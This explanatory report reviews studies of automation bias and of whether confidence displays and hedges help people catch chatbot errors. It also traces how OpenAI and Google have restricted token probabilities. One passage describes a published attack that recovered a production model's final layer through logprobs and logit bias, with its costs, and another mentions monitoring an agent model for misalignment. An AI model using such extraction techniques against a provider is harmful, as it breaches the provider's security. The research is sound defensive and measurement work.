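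The pathology study by Rosbach and colleagues shows that wrong automated advice can mislead people who don't defer to it completely. Twenty-eight experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI estimate beside each image. An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold that matters for some genetic tests. In 38 of the 560 assisted assessments, about 7%, an expert who had been right alone switched to the wrong side, matching a wrong AI estimate. In 29 others, a correct AI estimate led an expert to correct a mistake. By this measure, following the AI did slightly more harm than good, although the experts' estimates moved closer to the truth on average. The experts did not repeat the task without AI for comparison, so some of the 38 errors may be ordinary variation between readings.

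On average, the experts' final estimates gave a weight of 0.55 to their own first estimate and 0.44 to the AI's. Suppose that an expert first says 20%, correctly below the threshold, and the AI says 40%. An average with weights of 0.56 and 0.44 gives

0.56 × 20 + 0.44 × 40 = 28.8%

which is above the threshold. This expert trusted their own judgement more than the machine's and still ended up with the wrong answer.

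Evidence from hospitals is more limited but consistent with this. *Black Box Warning*, a 2023 article on language models in infectious disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a quarter of the wrong automated readings of atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, and 10% of cases led to unnecessary drugs. NYU Langone Health, a New York hospital system, tested AI-written summaries for 100 admissions. Residents edited a smaller share of the AI summaries than of those written by physicians, although senior doctors found more inaccuracies in the AI summaries, according to *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* in Becker's Hospital Review.

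### Why the rates differ so much

Part of the gap between the 7% in pathology and the much larger effect among radiologists comes from using different denominators. Rosbach and colleagues divided by all assessments, including those where the AI was right or the expert was already wrong, while Dratsch and colleagues looked only at mammograms with wrong suggestions. The choice also matters for Chanda and colleagues' results, where 17 reversals are 2% of all 736 decisions but 35% of the 48 in which a physician who was initially right received wrong advice.

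The 79.7% baseline for inexperienced radiologists comes from mammograms with correct suggestions, so the drop to 19.8% combines the help from good advice with the harm from bad advice. Chanda and colleagues isolated the harm better by comparing assisted answers with unassisted ones.

Experience affects how readily people follow wrong automated advice. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 radiology residents written breast-imaging cases, each with an AI estimate of cancer risk, and asked what should happen next. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 21 clinicians with software that suggests whether a child is autistic.

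| Experiment | Group | Correct with right advice | Correct with wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dratsch and colleagues | Inexperienced radiologists | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Moderately experienced radiologists | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Dratsch and colleagues | Very experienced radiologists | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Early-stage residents | 77.3% | 45.3% |
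| Dusunceli Atman and colleagues | Advanced residents | 90.7% | 89.3% |
| Leroy and colleagues | Clinicians in training | 68.8% | 0% |
| Leroy and colleagues | Fully trained clinicians | 56.3% | 66.7% |

The zero is weak evidence because only about ten decisions in that study involved wrong advice. The contrast between the two groups of residents is based on more data, with 300 evaluations in all. It also fits their confidence in the wrong estimates, which had a median of 1 out of 5 among advanced residents and 3 among early-stage residents. Members of the public who ask a chatbot about a drug are probably more like the early-stage residents.

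To test the effect of time pressure, Rosbach and colleagues put a ten-second countdown on half of the images. Participants wrongly overturned 19 assessments with the countdown and 19 without it. However, with the countdown, the average error in those assessments grew from 19 to 28 percentage points, and the weight participants placed on the AI's estimate rose from 0.41 to 0.48.

The effort needed to correct wrong advice also affects how often people follow it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 online workers to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. The researchers had chosen every figure themselves but presented each with the words "according to the AI". Half of the workers only had to mark a wrong figure as incorrect, while the other half also had to supply the right one. The second group made fewer corrections and missed more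 errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a broad review of AI risks, cites this result as an example of how mental shortcuts contribute to automation bias. But the second group was no less accurate overall, because it also rejected fewer correct figures.

Whether an error was easy to recognise mattered far more. Workers caught 82% of simple slips such as confused digits, but only 31% of errors they could spot only if they understood the rules for counting emissions. The paracetamol mistake is one of the harder ones, since a reader has to know the limit on a single dose to spot it.

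In Beck and colleagues' study, 1,230 of the workers also answered a survey about their attitudes to AI. Those with favourable views missed more errors and were less accurate. This correlation doesn't show that their views caused the mistakes. Suspicion also helped in this test because four of the seven scored figures were wrong. With a system that is right 95% of the time, the same suspicion might well lower accuracy. Neither a bonus for the most accurate workers nor a run of three wrong figures at the start made a clear difference.

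People may check more carefully when the task is their own. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) reports that several experiments showing automation bias used online workers with no stake in the outcome, and that evidence of the bias was much weaker when experts did tasks similar to their jobs. Someone deciding how many tablets to take has a stake in the outcome but usually lacks the expertise.

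The experiments also differ from ordinary use in when people see the advice. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a report from Columbia University's Department of Biomedical Informatics, describes research in which physicians and laypeople deferred more to an AI recommendation if they saw it before forming their own view. The pathologists and dermatologists had all committed to an answer before seeing the advice. People who ask a chatbot a question often have no answer of their own, so those two experiments may understate how readily they follow wrong advice.

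A more accurate system gives people fewer wrong answers to follow, but also less reason to check. On average, the first effect can outweigh the second. Suppose a person is right on 700 of 1,000 questions, a system is right 90% of the time whether or not the person is, and the person switches to the system's answer at the rates that Chanda and colleagues measured. The system is wrong on 70 of the 700 questions the person got right, and the person switches to the wrong answer on about 25 of them. It is right on 270 of the 300 the person got wrong, and the person adopts about 174 of those answers. The net gain is nearly 150 correct answers.

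Real errors overlap more than this, since questions that are hard for people are often hard for models. Switching rates may also change as trust grows. The calculation still shows how automation bias can coexist with generally good results. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) found that 76 of 87 studies comparing clinicians with and without AI reported a positive outcome. Most studies in their review measured short-term task performance rather than patient outcomes.

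### When people reject correct advice

The same people who follow wrong advice also turn down good advice. In the dermatology study, the physician was wrong at first and the model was right in 171 decisions. Physicians failed to adopt the correct answer in 61 of these (36%), almost the same rate at which they gave up their own correct answers. In the emissions task, only 21% of workers accepted a figure that was correct but looked wrong to anyone unfamiliar with a technical distinction.

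People may also reject automated advice that is correct. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave 50 physicians a set of difficult written cases and let half of the physicians use GPT-4. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The trial did not measure why the physicians gained so little. They may have dismissed correct suggestions or asked the model poor questions.

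Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. A notice under every reply that AI can make mistakes may reduce how often users follow wrong advice, but it doesn't help them choose which replies to doubt, and some users will reject correct answers because of it. To improve both kinds of decision, a warning has to appear more often on wrong answers than on right ones.

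This evidence supports showing uncertainty to users. Trained physicians followed planted errors, and the emissions workers missed most of the mistakes that required specialist knowledge, so a developer cannot assume that users will find errors unaided. People also respond to cues about a particular answer. The dermatologists kept 23 of 25 correct answers when no source seemed to support the model's wrong answer. A well-placed uncertainty warning might also help users resist wrong answers.

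But a confidence number is also automated advice, about whether the answer needs checking, and it too can be wrong. A reassuring "95%" beside a wrong dose might mislead a reader much as the convincing citations misled the dermatologists. In the study by Dusunceli Atman and colleagues, early-stage residents chose the right next step in 92% of malignant cases when the AI's risk percentage was accurate and in 48% when it was misleadingly low. That percentage described the patient's risk rather than the model's reliability, and it came with a written interpretation, so the evidence is indirect. A direct test has to vary the confidence display itself and count both the errors people catch and the correct answers they abandon.

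## Does showing confidence help people catch the model's errors?

A confidence display can make people's trust more selective without making their decisions more accurate. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, found this with 72 online workers who guessed whether people in the 1994 US census earned more than $50,000 a year. The workers saw eight attributes of each person, such as age and occupation, and made a prediction. They then chose to submit either their own prediction or a statistical model's, sometimes without seeing the model's. They earned five cents for a correct choice and lost two for a wrong one. Half of the workers saw a confidence display showing how often the model was right on similar people, for example 8 times out of 10.

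These numbers were well calibrated. When the model's confidence was above 80%, workers who could see it chose the model's prediction more often than workers who couldn't, who relied on the model about equally at every level of confidence. But showing the confidence made no significant difference to the accuracy of the workers' final answers.

On their own, the workers were right 65% of the time and the model 75%. The workers were less accurate than the model at every level of model confidence, including the lowest. Cases that were hard for the model were hard for people too, so a worker who saw a low confidence score and kept their own answer usually gained nothing. At high confidence, the worker and the model mostly agreed already, so trusting the model more changed few decisions.

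### When a confidence number can raise accuracy

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It is right on 90% of 80 questions and on 60% of the other 20, and it displays those percentages accurately. Alone, it gets 72 + 12 = 84 right. A user who accepts the 80 confident answers and takes over the 20 doubtful ones gets

72 + 20*h*

right, where *h* is the user's own accuracy on the doubtful questions. The total is 87 if *h* is 75%, 84 if it is 60%, and 82 if it is 50%. To beat the model, the user has to know something about the doubtful questions that the model doesn't, or be able to find it out. The person with the paracetamol may know little about dosing but can read the leaflet. If the leaflet makes such a user right on 95% of the doubtful questions, the total rises to 91.

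A display can also help by discouraging users from rejecting good answers. If a user without the display overrides 10 of the 80 confident answers and gets 7 of those right, where the model would have got 9, the total number of correct answers falls from 84 to 82. A display that stops these overrides brings the total back to 84, which is an improvement for the user but only matches what the model achieves alone.

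Zhang and colleagues tried to give some workers an advantage over the model by training a version without marital status, the most informative attribute, and telling those workers that they had this extra information. The extra information made no significant difference to the workers' results. The model trained without it was still 83% accurate on ordinary test data, compared with 84% for the full model, so removing the attribute added few errors for the workers to correct.

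### Hedges and highlights in a chatbot's answers

A language model can express uncertainty in the answer itself. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 online workers eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source. Three groups also saw answers adapted from Microsoft's Copilot, half of which were wrong. In one group, half of the answers began with a first-person hedge such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". Another group saw impersonal hedges such as "It's not clear, but it seems like". The researchers placed the hedges at random, so a hedged answer was no more likely to be wrong than an unhedged one.

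Workers who saw no hedges agreed with 81% of the system's answers and got 64% of the questions right. With first-person hedges, agreement fell to 75% and accuracy rose to 73%. Impersonal hedges raised accuracy to 68%, but this increase was not statistically significant. The group without AI answers, most of whom searched the internet, scored 74%, so first-person hedges reversed most of the drop in accuracy that the system had caused.

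The hedges seem to have worked by making the workers warier of the whole system, since they carried no information about which answers were wrong. When the system was wrong, workers who never saw a hedge got 33% of the questions right. Workers in the first-person group got 44% right even when the wrong answer had no hedge, and 52% when it had one. A hedge on a correct answer lowered accuracy from 92% to 89%. As in the emissions experiment, wariness helped because so many of the answers were wrong.

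In the first-person group, a hedge raised users' accuracy by 8.4 percentage points when the model's answer was wrong and lowered it by 3.0 points when the answer was right. Hedging therefore helps on average only if the hedged answers are right less than about 74% of the time. As a rough estimate for a better model, if it gets 900 of 1,000 questions right and hedges 170 answers at random, about 17 of the hedged answers will be wrong and 153 right. Users would then end up with about three fewer correct answers than with no hedges.

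Now let a detector choose where to hedge. If it catches 80% of the 100 wrong answers and wrongly flags 10% of the 900 right ones, it also produces 170 hedges, and the change is

80 × 0.084 − 90 × 0.030 ≈ 4

more correct answers. Good targeting turns a loss into a gain, but the gain is tiny because a hedge changes so few decisions. People might respond more strongly once they learned that the hedges were usually justified. The estimate also relies on an exploratory analysis of a single experiment, and hedging does not always help even on average. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) describes research in which it made users less confident and less likely to accept answers, without making them more accurate.

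A more detailed display could show people where to look. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) compared three levels of detail with 192 participants and similar medical questions. GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers in advance, and half were wrong. One group saw a single uncertainty percentage for the whole answer. Another saw a diagram of the reasoning with a percentage on each step. A third saw red shading on individual words, darker where the model had given the word a lower probability. A fourth saw no uncertainty information. Only the shading used an internal uncertainty signal, since the other two displays used confidence the model had stated.

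None of the displays significantly changed accuracy, which was between 62% and 66% in every group, but two of them changed how people used the answers. Word-level shading raised agreement with the model from 67% to 73%, on both right and wrong answers, possibly because the unshaded words looked safe. But a false claim that the model makes consistently can have almost no shading.

The diagram made participants less likely to check outside sources. Those who saw it opened a link on 32% of questions, compared with 56% in the group shown no uncertainty, and searched the web on 25% instead of 34%. They checked less even though they were less confident in their own answers, and they agreed with the model no more often. One participant saw no need to check because the tool seemed to "summarize all key information". Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram let people judge reliability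 without leaving the page, which would mean they relied on the model's description of its own reasoning instead of independent evidence.

### What people take the number to mean

A confidence percentage can help people decide what to check only if they understand what it measures. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, showed mock-ups of confidence displays to eight young AI users in the United States. Some took the percentage as the chance that the answer was right. Others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate, or how closely the answer followed its source. One participant assumed that high confidence meant the system had already checked its work, so they didn't need to. Several switched between meanings during the interview. Someone who takes "85%" to mean "verified" has no reason to check a drug dose, even if about one in seven answers with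 that score is wrong.

The researchers also surveyed 1,000 American adults who used AI at least monthly. For health advice, 79% said it would be important to know when a chatbot was not confident. But asking a chatbot for a confidence rating was one of the least common ways respondents checked an answer. They more often searched online or looked at the sources, so they may not use confidence information even if they want it.

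Finally, the researchers showed each of 5,151 adults a screenshot of one chatbot answer about plant care, a physics problem or the dose of labetalol, a drug for high blood pressure. Most participants saw a confidence label, a percentage, hedged or confident wording, or sources, and some saw only the answer. The researchers set each confidence cue to high or low regardless of whether the answer was right.

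Participants rated the accuracy of high-confidence answers at 3.77 on average and low-confidence answers at 3.62, on a scale from 1 to 5. The ratings for right and wrong answers differed by the same amount, so an arbitrary confidence cue influenced people about as much as whether the answer was right. This is especially concerning for the labetalol question, where the wrong answer gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day instead of 100 mg.

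The researchers then told participants whether the answer was correct and asked again how much they trusted the chatbot. The differences between the types of display disappeared. An estimate of whether an answer is right has little value to someone who already knows, so this result doesn't show that the displays were useless. A patient deciding about a tablet usually isn't told first whether the chatbot's answer is correct. The experiment measured impressions of a single image and didn't ask participants to make a decision, so it can't show how many errors a display would help people catch.

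The confidence cue had one lasting effect. After the reveal, trust fell by an average of 0.57 points among people who had seen high confidence and 0.41 among those who had seen low confidence. These averages include correct answers, for which trust rose. Warren and colleagues conclude that chatbots may do better to err on the side of low confidence.

### When the number itself is wrong

Understating confidence also has a drawback. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 126 people to identify cities from photographs. Each participant chose an answer, saw an AI system's suggestion with a confidence percentage, and could then change it. The system was right 70% of the time for everyone, but its displayed confidence averaged 60%, 70% or 80%, depending on the group.

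| Average confidence shown | Improvement over people's first answers | Share who judged the display correctly as too low or too high |
|---|---|---|
| 60% (too low) | 6.5 percentage points | 29% |
| 70% (matches accuracy) | 11.9 percentage points | Not applicable |
| 80% (too high) | 7.2 percentage points | 26% |

Displayed confidence that was too high led people to adopt more wrong suggestions, and confidence that was too low led them to reject more right ones. Most participants in both groups thought the display was about right. An error of ten points therefore reduced the benefit of the advice by around 40% without most people noticing. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol overstates its confidence by more than that. However, every participant saw some percentage, so we can't conclude from the experiment whether showing a calibrated percentage is better than showing none.

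Li and colleagues repeated the experiment with another 126 people. They told participants whether the system was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them feedback after each practice photograph. About three quarters of those with a miscalibrated system now recognised the problem. They could have corrected for it by adding or subtracting ten points, but instead they trusted the system's suggestions less. Those with the overconfident system adopted fewer wrong suggestions but rejected more right ones. The overall results did not improve significantly.

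People may also misjudge a number that is accurate. Prospect theory, a model of decisions under risk by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, holds that people treat unlikely events as more likely than they are and likely events as less likely. A standard formula for the perceived weight of a probability *p* is

w(*p*) = *p*^γ / (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ)

where a smaller γ means more distortion. Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, used a γ of 0.71, which earlier research had estimated for Americans. At that value, a displayed 90% feels like 79%, and a displayed 10% feels like 17%.

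In one experiment, 150 online workers saw rain forecasts and said how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. Calibrating the forecasts did not by itself bring the workers' decisions closer to the predictions. Adjusting the calibrated probabilities to offset how people were expected to distort them brought the decisions closer, although the workers did not report more trust. A second experiment, on loan approvals, gave similar results.

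This correction means showing roughly 90% when the true probability is 79%. The user might then act as if they had understood the true figure, but an auditor who compared the displayed numbers with outcomes would find them overconfident. Nizri and colleagues also measured how closely decisions followed the predictions, not whether the decisions were good.

In a 2022 study by Vodrahalli and colleagues, exaggerated confidence made people more accurate, but in Li and colleagues' experiment it made them less accurate. Both results can be true if the effect depends on how much people already rely on the advice. Exaggeration can help people who ignore good advice, but it harms those who already rely on the advice too much. A single display can't easily suit both groups.

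### How researchers test uncertainty methods

Most research on uncertainty signals does not measure these reactions. Devic, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Calibration to Collaboration* that researchers usually justify uncertainty methods as helping users but seldom design or test them for human decisions. They reviewed 40 methods for language models and 22 benchmarks, each used in at least two of the papers on those methods. Fifteen benchmarks were multiple choice, a format that real requests rarely take. Only two combined a realistic task, realistic inputs and questions that people find hard. By the reviewers' criteria, none involved serious consequences for a bad decision.

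Nineteen of the methods learn from data, but only ten of their papers tested whether the method still worked on data unlike the training set. Only one of the 22 benchmarks deliberately included questions with more than one reasonable answer. The dosing question that leaves out when the patient took the first tablet also has more than one reasonable answer, so a benchmark with one correct answer per question can't test whether a display would handle it well.

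Devic and colleagues also question calibration as a goal. They cite theoretical work showing that calibrated confidence does not guarantee the best joint decisions, because the best display depends on how the user's knowledge relates to the model's. Suppose that ten of the 20 doubtful questions in the example above are about doses, and the user is a pharmacist who is right on 95% of those and 45% of the other ten. A display of 60% on all 20 is perfectly calibrated. If the pharmacist takes over all 20, the expected total is 72 + 9.5 + 4.5 = 86 correct answers. Taking over only the dosing questions and leaving the other ten to the model gives 72 + 9.5 + 6 = 87.5. To make that choice, the pharmacist needs both the model's number and a sound judgement of their own strengths.

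Devic and colleagues propose testing this by comparing people who have AI advice with uncertainty, people who have the advice alone, and people who have no advice. Kim and colleagues' experiment had all three groups. People who saw first-person hedges did better than those who had the advice alone, but no better than those who had no advice. However, the system was wrong half the time, which made it easier for people without advice to do as well.

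One objection to the critique is that simple benchmarks provide the technical groundwork, and that human studies are too slow and expensive to run for each new method. Devic and colleagues reply that research on AI explanations also began with technical measures, and changed direction after experiments showed that explanations sometimes made people's decisions worse. They also point to a sepsis warning tool from the healthcare software company Epic, which performed poorly in hospitals and lost clinicians' trust. They consider such failures worse than the time and expense of testing with people first.

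Their argument is persuasive for uncertainty shown to users, but it applies less to monitoring. Devic and colleagues limit their critique to methods meant to support human decisions, and accept that the usual measures may already suit selective prediction, in which a system withholds answers it is unsure of. Progress on benchmarks is therefore better evidence that a developer can sort answers by reliability than that showing uncertainty will help users.

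### Professionals and everyday conversations

Professionals should be better able than lay users to correct a doubtful answer, but medical studies have often tested the effect of showing explanations rather than confidence. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) compared a conventional AI system for telling melanomas from moles with one that also explained its diagnoses in terms dermatologists use. Dermatologists trusted the system more, and were more confident in their own diagnoses, when it gave explanations. But higher trust helps patients only if it rises more for right diagnoses than for wrong ones. In a small follow-up to their income experiment, Zhang and colleagues found no sign that explanations helped people judge when to trust the model.

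The dermatology researchers also warn that if a system marks part of a mole and the doctor finds a suspicious feature there, the doctor may assume the system used that feature, although the mark shows only which area it used. Highlighted text may carry the same risk, because a reader could find a plausible reason for the highlighting and stop looking for the real error.

The evidence from programmers is more encouraging. Warren and colleagues describe a study by Vasconcelos and colleagues in which highlighting code that was likely to need editing helped programmers finish faster. Programmers can run the code and correct it, so a useful highlight saves them time searching. The highlights also predicted what the user would need to change, which is more relevant to the user's task than how probable each piece of code was. Warren and colleagues also cite an experiment on general language model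 answers, in which highlighting uncertain passages reduced reliance on wrong answers but led people to reject more correct ones.

Records of ordinary conversations suggest that hedged wording has little influence on what people question. In *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, Biswas and Lin (2026) used a language model to classify 489,283 user replies from two public collections of chatbot conversations. About 369,000 of the replies responded to a claim or recommendation that someone could check. In 71% of these, the user carried on without asking for support for the answer or disputing it.

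After hedged answers, the ratio of users who asked for evidence or confirmation to those who simply carried on was 10% higher. The ratio of users who disputed the answer to those who carried on was 4% higher. In conversations that began with a technical problem, hedging was associated with more checking but fewer disputes, perhaps because users took the hedge as an invitation to diagnose the problem further. The opening topic, the user's purpose and the stage of the conversation predicted the reaction better than features of the answer did (AUC 0.59 versus 0.55), but both results were close to chance.

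These findings are correlations. A model may hedge on questions where users would have doubted its answer anyway, and the records don't include searches or conversations outside the chat. The hedges also came from the models' normal writing, not from a tested uncertainty signal. In one of the collections, 62% of replies from xAI's Grok expressed some uncertainty, which is too many to show users which few to check.

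### Would better conditions change the results?

Supporters of disclosure can object that these experiments don't test it fairly. Most lasted less than an hour and used lay participants, who had to judge questions they couldn't settle and had no chance to learn what the numbers meant. A pharmacist who saw the same display every working day could learn how often answers marked 70% were wrong, and which kinds of answers were worth checking.

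This reply is partly right, but each condition it asks for was present in some of the experiments.

| Experiment | Where the displayed confidence came from | Feedback on outcomes | Search or sources provided for checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Calibrated statistical model | After every case | No |
| Kim and colleagues | Hedges placed at random | No | Yes |
| Villavicencio and colleagues | Token probabilities or stated confidence | No | Yes |
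| Li and colleagues, second experiment | Percentages averaging 60%, 70% or 80% | During practice | No |
| Nizri and colleagues | Statistical model, with and without calibration | After every case | No |

The workers in Zhang and colleagues' experiment had 20 practice cases with feedback and then 40 more, so a lack of practice can't explain the result. They learned to trust the model selectively, but they still had no better answers of their own to replace its doubtful ones. Villavicencio and colleagues found no gain in accuracy even though their participants had links and a search tool, so a lack of outside information can't explain that result either.

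But no experiment in the table combined a signal that reliably picks out wrong answers, enough feedback for people to learn the signal, and a practical way to check answers. In the 100-question example, that combination raises the total from 84 to 91. Nor did any experiment display the output of a probe trained on answers known to be right or wrong, although such probes are among the most accurate detectors on familiar questions. The results are therefore evidence against the displays that researchers have tried, but much weaker evidence against showing a good probe's output to an experienced pharmacist. They also don't show that such a display would work, so a developer would need to test it.

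A numerical confidence also lets people weigh the chance of an error against the harm it would do, and counting right and wrong answers misses this benefit. Nizri and colleagues give the example of a couple planning an outdoor wedding, who may move it indoors at a 30% chance of rain even though a dry day is more likely. Similarly, a 10% chance of error may be acceptable in advice about a houseplant but far too high in advice about a dose of paracetamol. Someone who uses the display to check only the answers where a mistake would be dangerous could avoid serious harm while barely changing their overall accuracy, and most of these experiments would record that as no effect.

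## Which products show uncertainty today, and which have stopped?

Chatbot users can rarely weigh the chance of an error in this way, because the main products don't show it. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot have all carried a notice near the text box that the system can make mistakes, but the notice is the same whether the answer is right or wrong.

Hedged wording does vary from answer to answer, but it is still stated confidence, written by the model itself, and companies that build on a model can make it hedge more or less. OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.2*, a guide for programmers, suggests prompts that tell the model to point out ambiguous questions and to avoid absolute claims when it is unsure. For legal, financial and safety-sensitive answers, a further prompt tells the model to reread its draft and soften language that is too strong.

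By contrast, a sample prompt in OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells the model not to add unsolicited warnings or disclaimers "due to hypothetical risk". OpenAI offers this prompt to customers whose agents stop too often to ask for approval, but a pharmacy chain that copied it into a dosing assistant might lose useful warnings along with the unnecessary ones. Two products built on the same model can therefore show very different amounts of doubt about the same answer.

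Google took another approach in 2023, when it added a double-check button to Bard, the chatbot it later renamed Gemini. The button runs a web search on the claims in an answer. It colours a statement green if the search finds similar content, and orange if the search finds content that probably disagrees or finds nothing relevant. Because the evidence comes from the web and not from the model, this check can catch an error that the model makes every time. But it can also reassure people wrongly. For the paracetamol reply, the search might confirm that 4,000 mg is the daily maximum, and the button would then colour that sentence green even though the single dose in the reply is too high. Users also have to press the button, and those who already trust the answer have little reason to do so.

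### Token probabilities for programmers

Programmers reach commercial models through an API, which lets their software send requests and receive replies. On 15 December 2023, OpenAI added token probabilities to Chat Completions, then its main API for chat models, according to its *Changelog* (2026). Customers could then get the logprob of each token in a reply and of the most likely alternatives, and use them to score an answer without sampling it several times.

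Access to logprobs narrowed when OpenAI began releasing reasoning models in September 2024. In *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one customer said they had used logprobs to judge confidence in answers that a model drew from retrieved documents. They had to stop when they moved from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini, and asked whether anyone had another method. Another user replied that no reasoning model had returned logprobs since the first, o1-preview.

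| Released | OpenAI model | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | GPT-4o | Available |
| September 2024 | o1-preview, o1-mini | Not available |
| April 2025 | GPT-4.1 | Available |
| August 2025 | GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, GPT-5 nano | Not available |
| November and December 2025 | GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 | Only with reasoning turned off |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Not available |
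| September 2026 | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning turned off |
| October 2026 | GPT-6.1 Terra | Only with reasoning turned off |

The rows for GPT-4o, o1 and GPT-4.1 are based on forum users' reports, and the others on OpenAI's documentation. Under the newer restriction, OpenAI tells customers to remove any request for token probabilities (logprobs) unless they set "reasoning effort" to "none", an option that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't have. With the other GPT-6 models, a customer can get a reasoned answer or token probabilities, but not both from the same request. Sending a second request with reasoning turned off doesn't solve the problem, because the probabilities would belong to the answer produced without reasoning.

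The loss may be smaller than it looks, because the average token probability of a reasoning model's visible answer would be a poor guide to its accuracy. Suppose the model has already written that two doses of 2,000 mg make 4,000 mg, which is within the limit. It will then answer "yes" with a probability near 1, whether or not the reasoning was sound. Any doubt would have appeared in the earlier steps, which OpenAI keeps hidden.

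OpenAI has not used this argument to explain the change. In its September 2026 *Changelog* entries, OpenAI lists the missing logprobs among the things to consider when moving to GPT-6 Astra, but gives no reason. One forum user guessed that OpenAI was already running a separate calculation to keep some information out of the logprobs and decided to drop the feature. Another, in *Why doesn't the Responses API support logprobs?*, suspected that logprobs revealed things OpenAI would rather hide, such as how much its models' outputs vary between identical requests. That thread was about the newer Responses API, launched in March 2025, which at first returned no logprobs for any model. A later post shows them working there with GPT-4.1 nano, so at least some of the gaps were temporary.

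In the GPT-6 Astra entry, OpenAI also announces that its systems will check the model's work as an agent for signs of misalignment and may stop a conversation for review. Customers who moved to Astra therefore got no token probabilities, while OpenAI monitored the model more closely. But OpenAI doesn't connect the two changes, and they are not evidence that it kept an uncertainty signal for its monitors.

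Some missing logprobs seem to be caused by faults rather than deliberate blocks. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a customer reported in 2026 that requests which had worked until a few days earlier now failed with a general server error. A deliberate block returns a different error message, that reasoning models don't support logprobs. Another user tested four models and found that GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 still returned the probability of the chosen token but failed when asked for two or more alternatives. A later post reported that GPT-5.4 had recovered but GPT-5.4 mini still failed.

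If an API returns only the probability of the chosen token, a developer can still calculate an average logprob, but not the entropy over the next token, which also requires the probabilities of the alternatives. A user in *GPT-5.1/5.2*, another thread on the forum, found that GPT-5.1 returned an empty list of logprobs whenever the reply had to follow a fixed format. A pharmacy might use such a format to get the maximum dose in a separate field, where a probability would be most useful.

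Google's newer models have also lost the feature. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, a thread on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt reported that Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.6 Flash returned no logprobs, although the older Gemini 2.5 Flash did, and asked whether this was a bug or a decision. The answer was that this was "WAI" ("working as intended") and that the 3.X models no longer return logprobs, but no reason was given.

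A customer who can't see token probabilities can still sample several answers and compare them, but this is expensive. OpenAI charges $10 per million output tokens for GPT-6.1 Sol. If a reply takes 2,000 tokens, including the reasoning, 100,000 replies a day cost $2,000. Sampling each reply ten times would cost $20,000 a day, so a company might do it only for questions where a mistake could hurt someone.

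### What detailed probabilities can give away

Companies also have a security reason to withhold probabilities, separate from any concern about users or oversight. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini et al., 2024) showed that detailed outputs from a public API could expose part of the model behind it. With OpenAI's permission, the researchers recovered the entire final layer of two small GPT-3-generation models, Ada and Babbage. This layer's weights turn a model's last activations into a score for each possible token. The researchers also worked out how many activations GPT-3.5 Turbo feeds into that layer for each token. OpenAI confirmed this number, and they agreed not to publish it. Recovering the layer cost a few hundred or a few thousand dollars, depending on the model.

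The researchers warned the affected companies in December 2023. Google changed its API after the standard 90 days, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both limited requests that combined logprobs with logit bias, a setting that makes chosen tokens more or less likely. The attack became considerably more expensive but remained possible. Anthropic had never offered logit bias, so its models were not vulnerable.

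The leak was serious, but Carlini and colleagues think their method probably can't be extended to the rest of a model. The fix also left ordinary logprobs available, and OpenAI still returned them for GPT-4.1, released more than a year later. The attack therefore explains the restriction of March 2024 much better than it explains the absence of logprobs from reasoning models. A company might also limit detailed probabilities because it fears that rivals would use them to train imitations of its model, a possible motive that Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) mention in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*.

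Finlayson and colleagues found a similar leak, and estimated that GPT-3.5 Turbo has about 4,096 activations per token at the final layer. But they prefer to treat the leak as a feature. A model's probabilities form a signature that shifts when the developer changes its weights even slightly. Customers who can read the signature can detect an unannounced update, infer what kind it was, and check which model the provider is running, rather than having to take the provider's word.

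Withholding logprobs helps protect a model from theft, but it also makes the provider more expensive to audit, because thieves and auditors need the same data. Finlayson and colleagues estimate that collecting the signature of a model like GPT-3.5 Turbo would cost $410 with logprobs and $16,384 without them, about 40 times as much.

The signature identifies a model but doesn't show whether its answers are right. An auditor would need the probabilities of particular answers to repeat OpenAI's GPT-4 calibration charts with a newer model, and GPT-6 Astra doesn't return them.

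### Probabilities for yes-or-no questions

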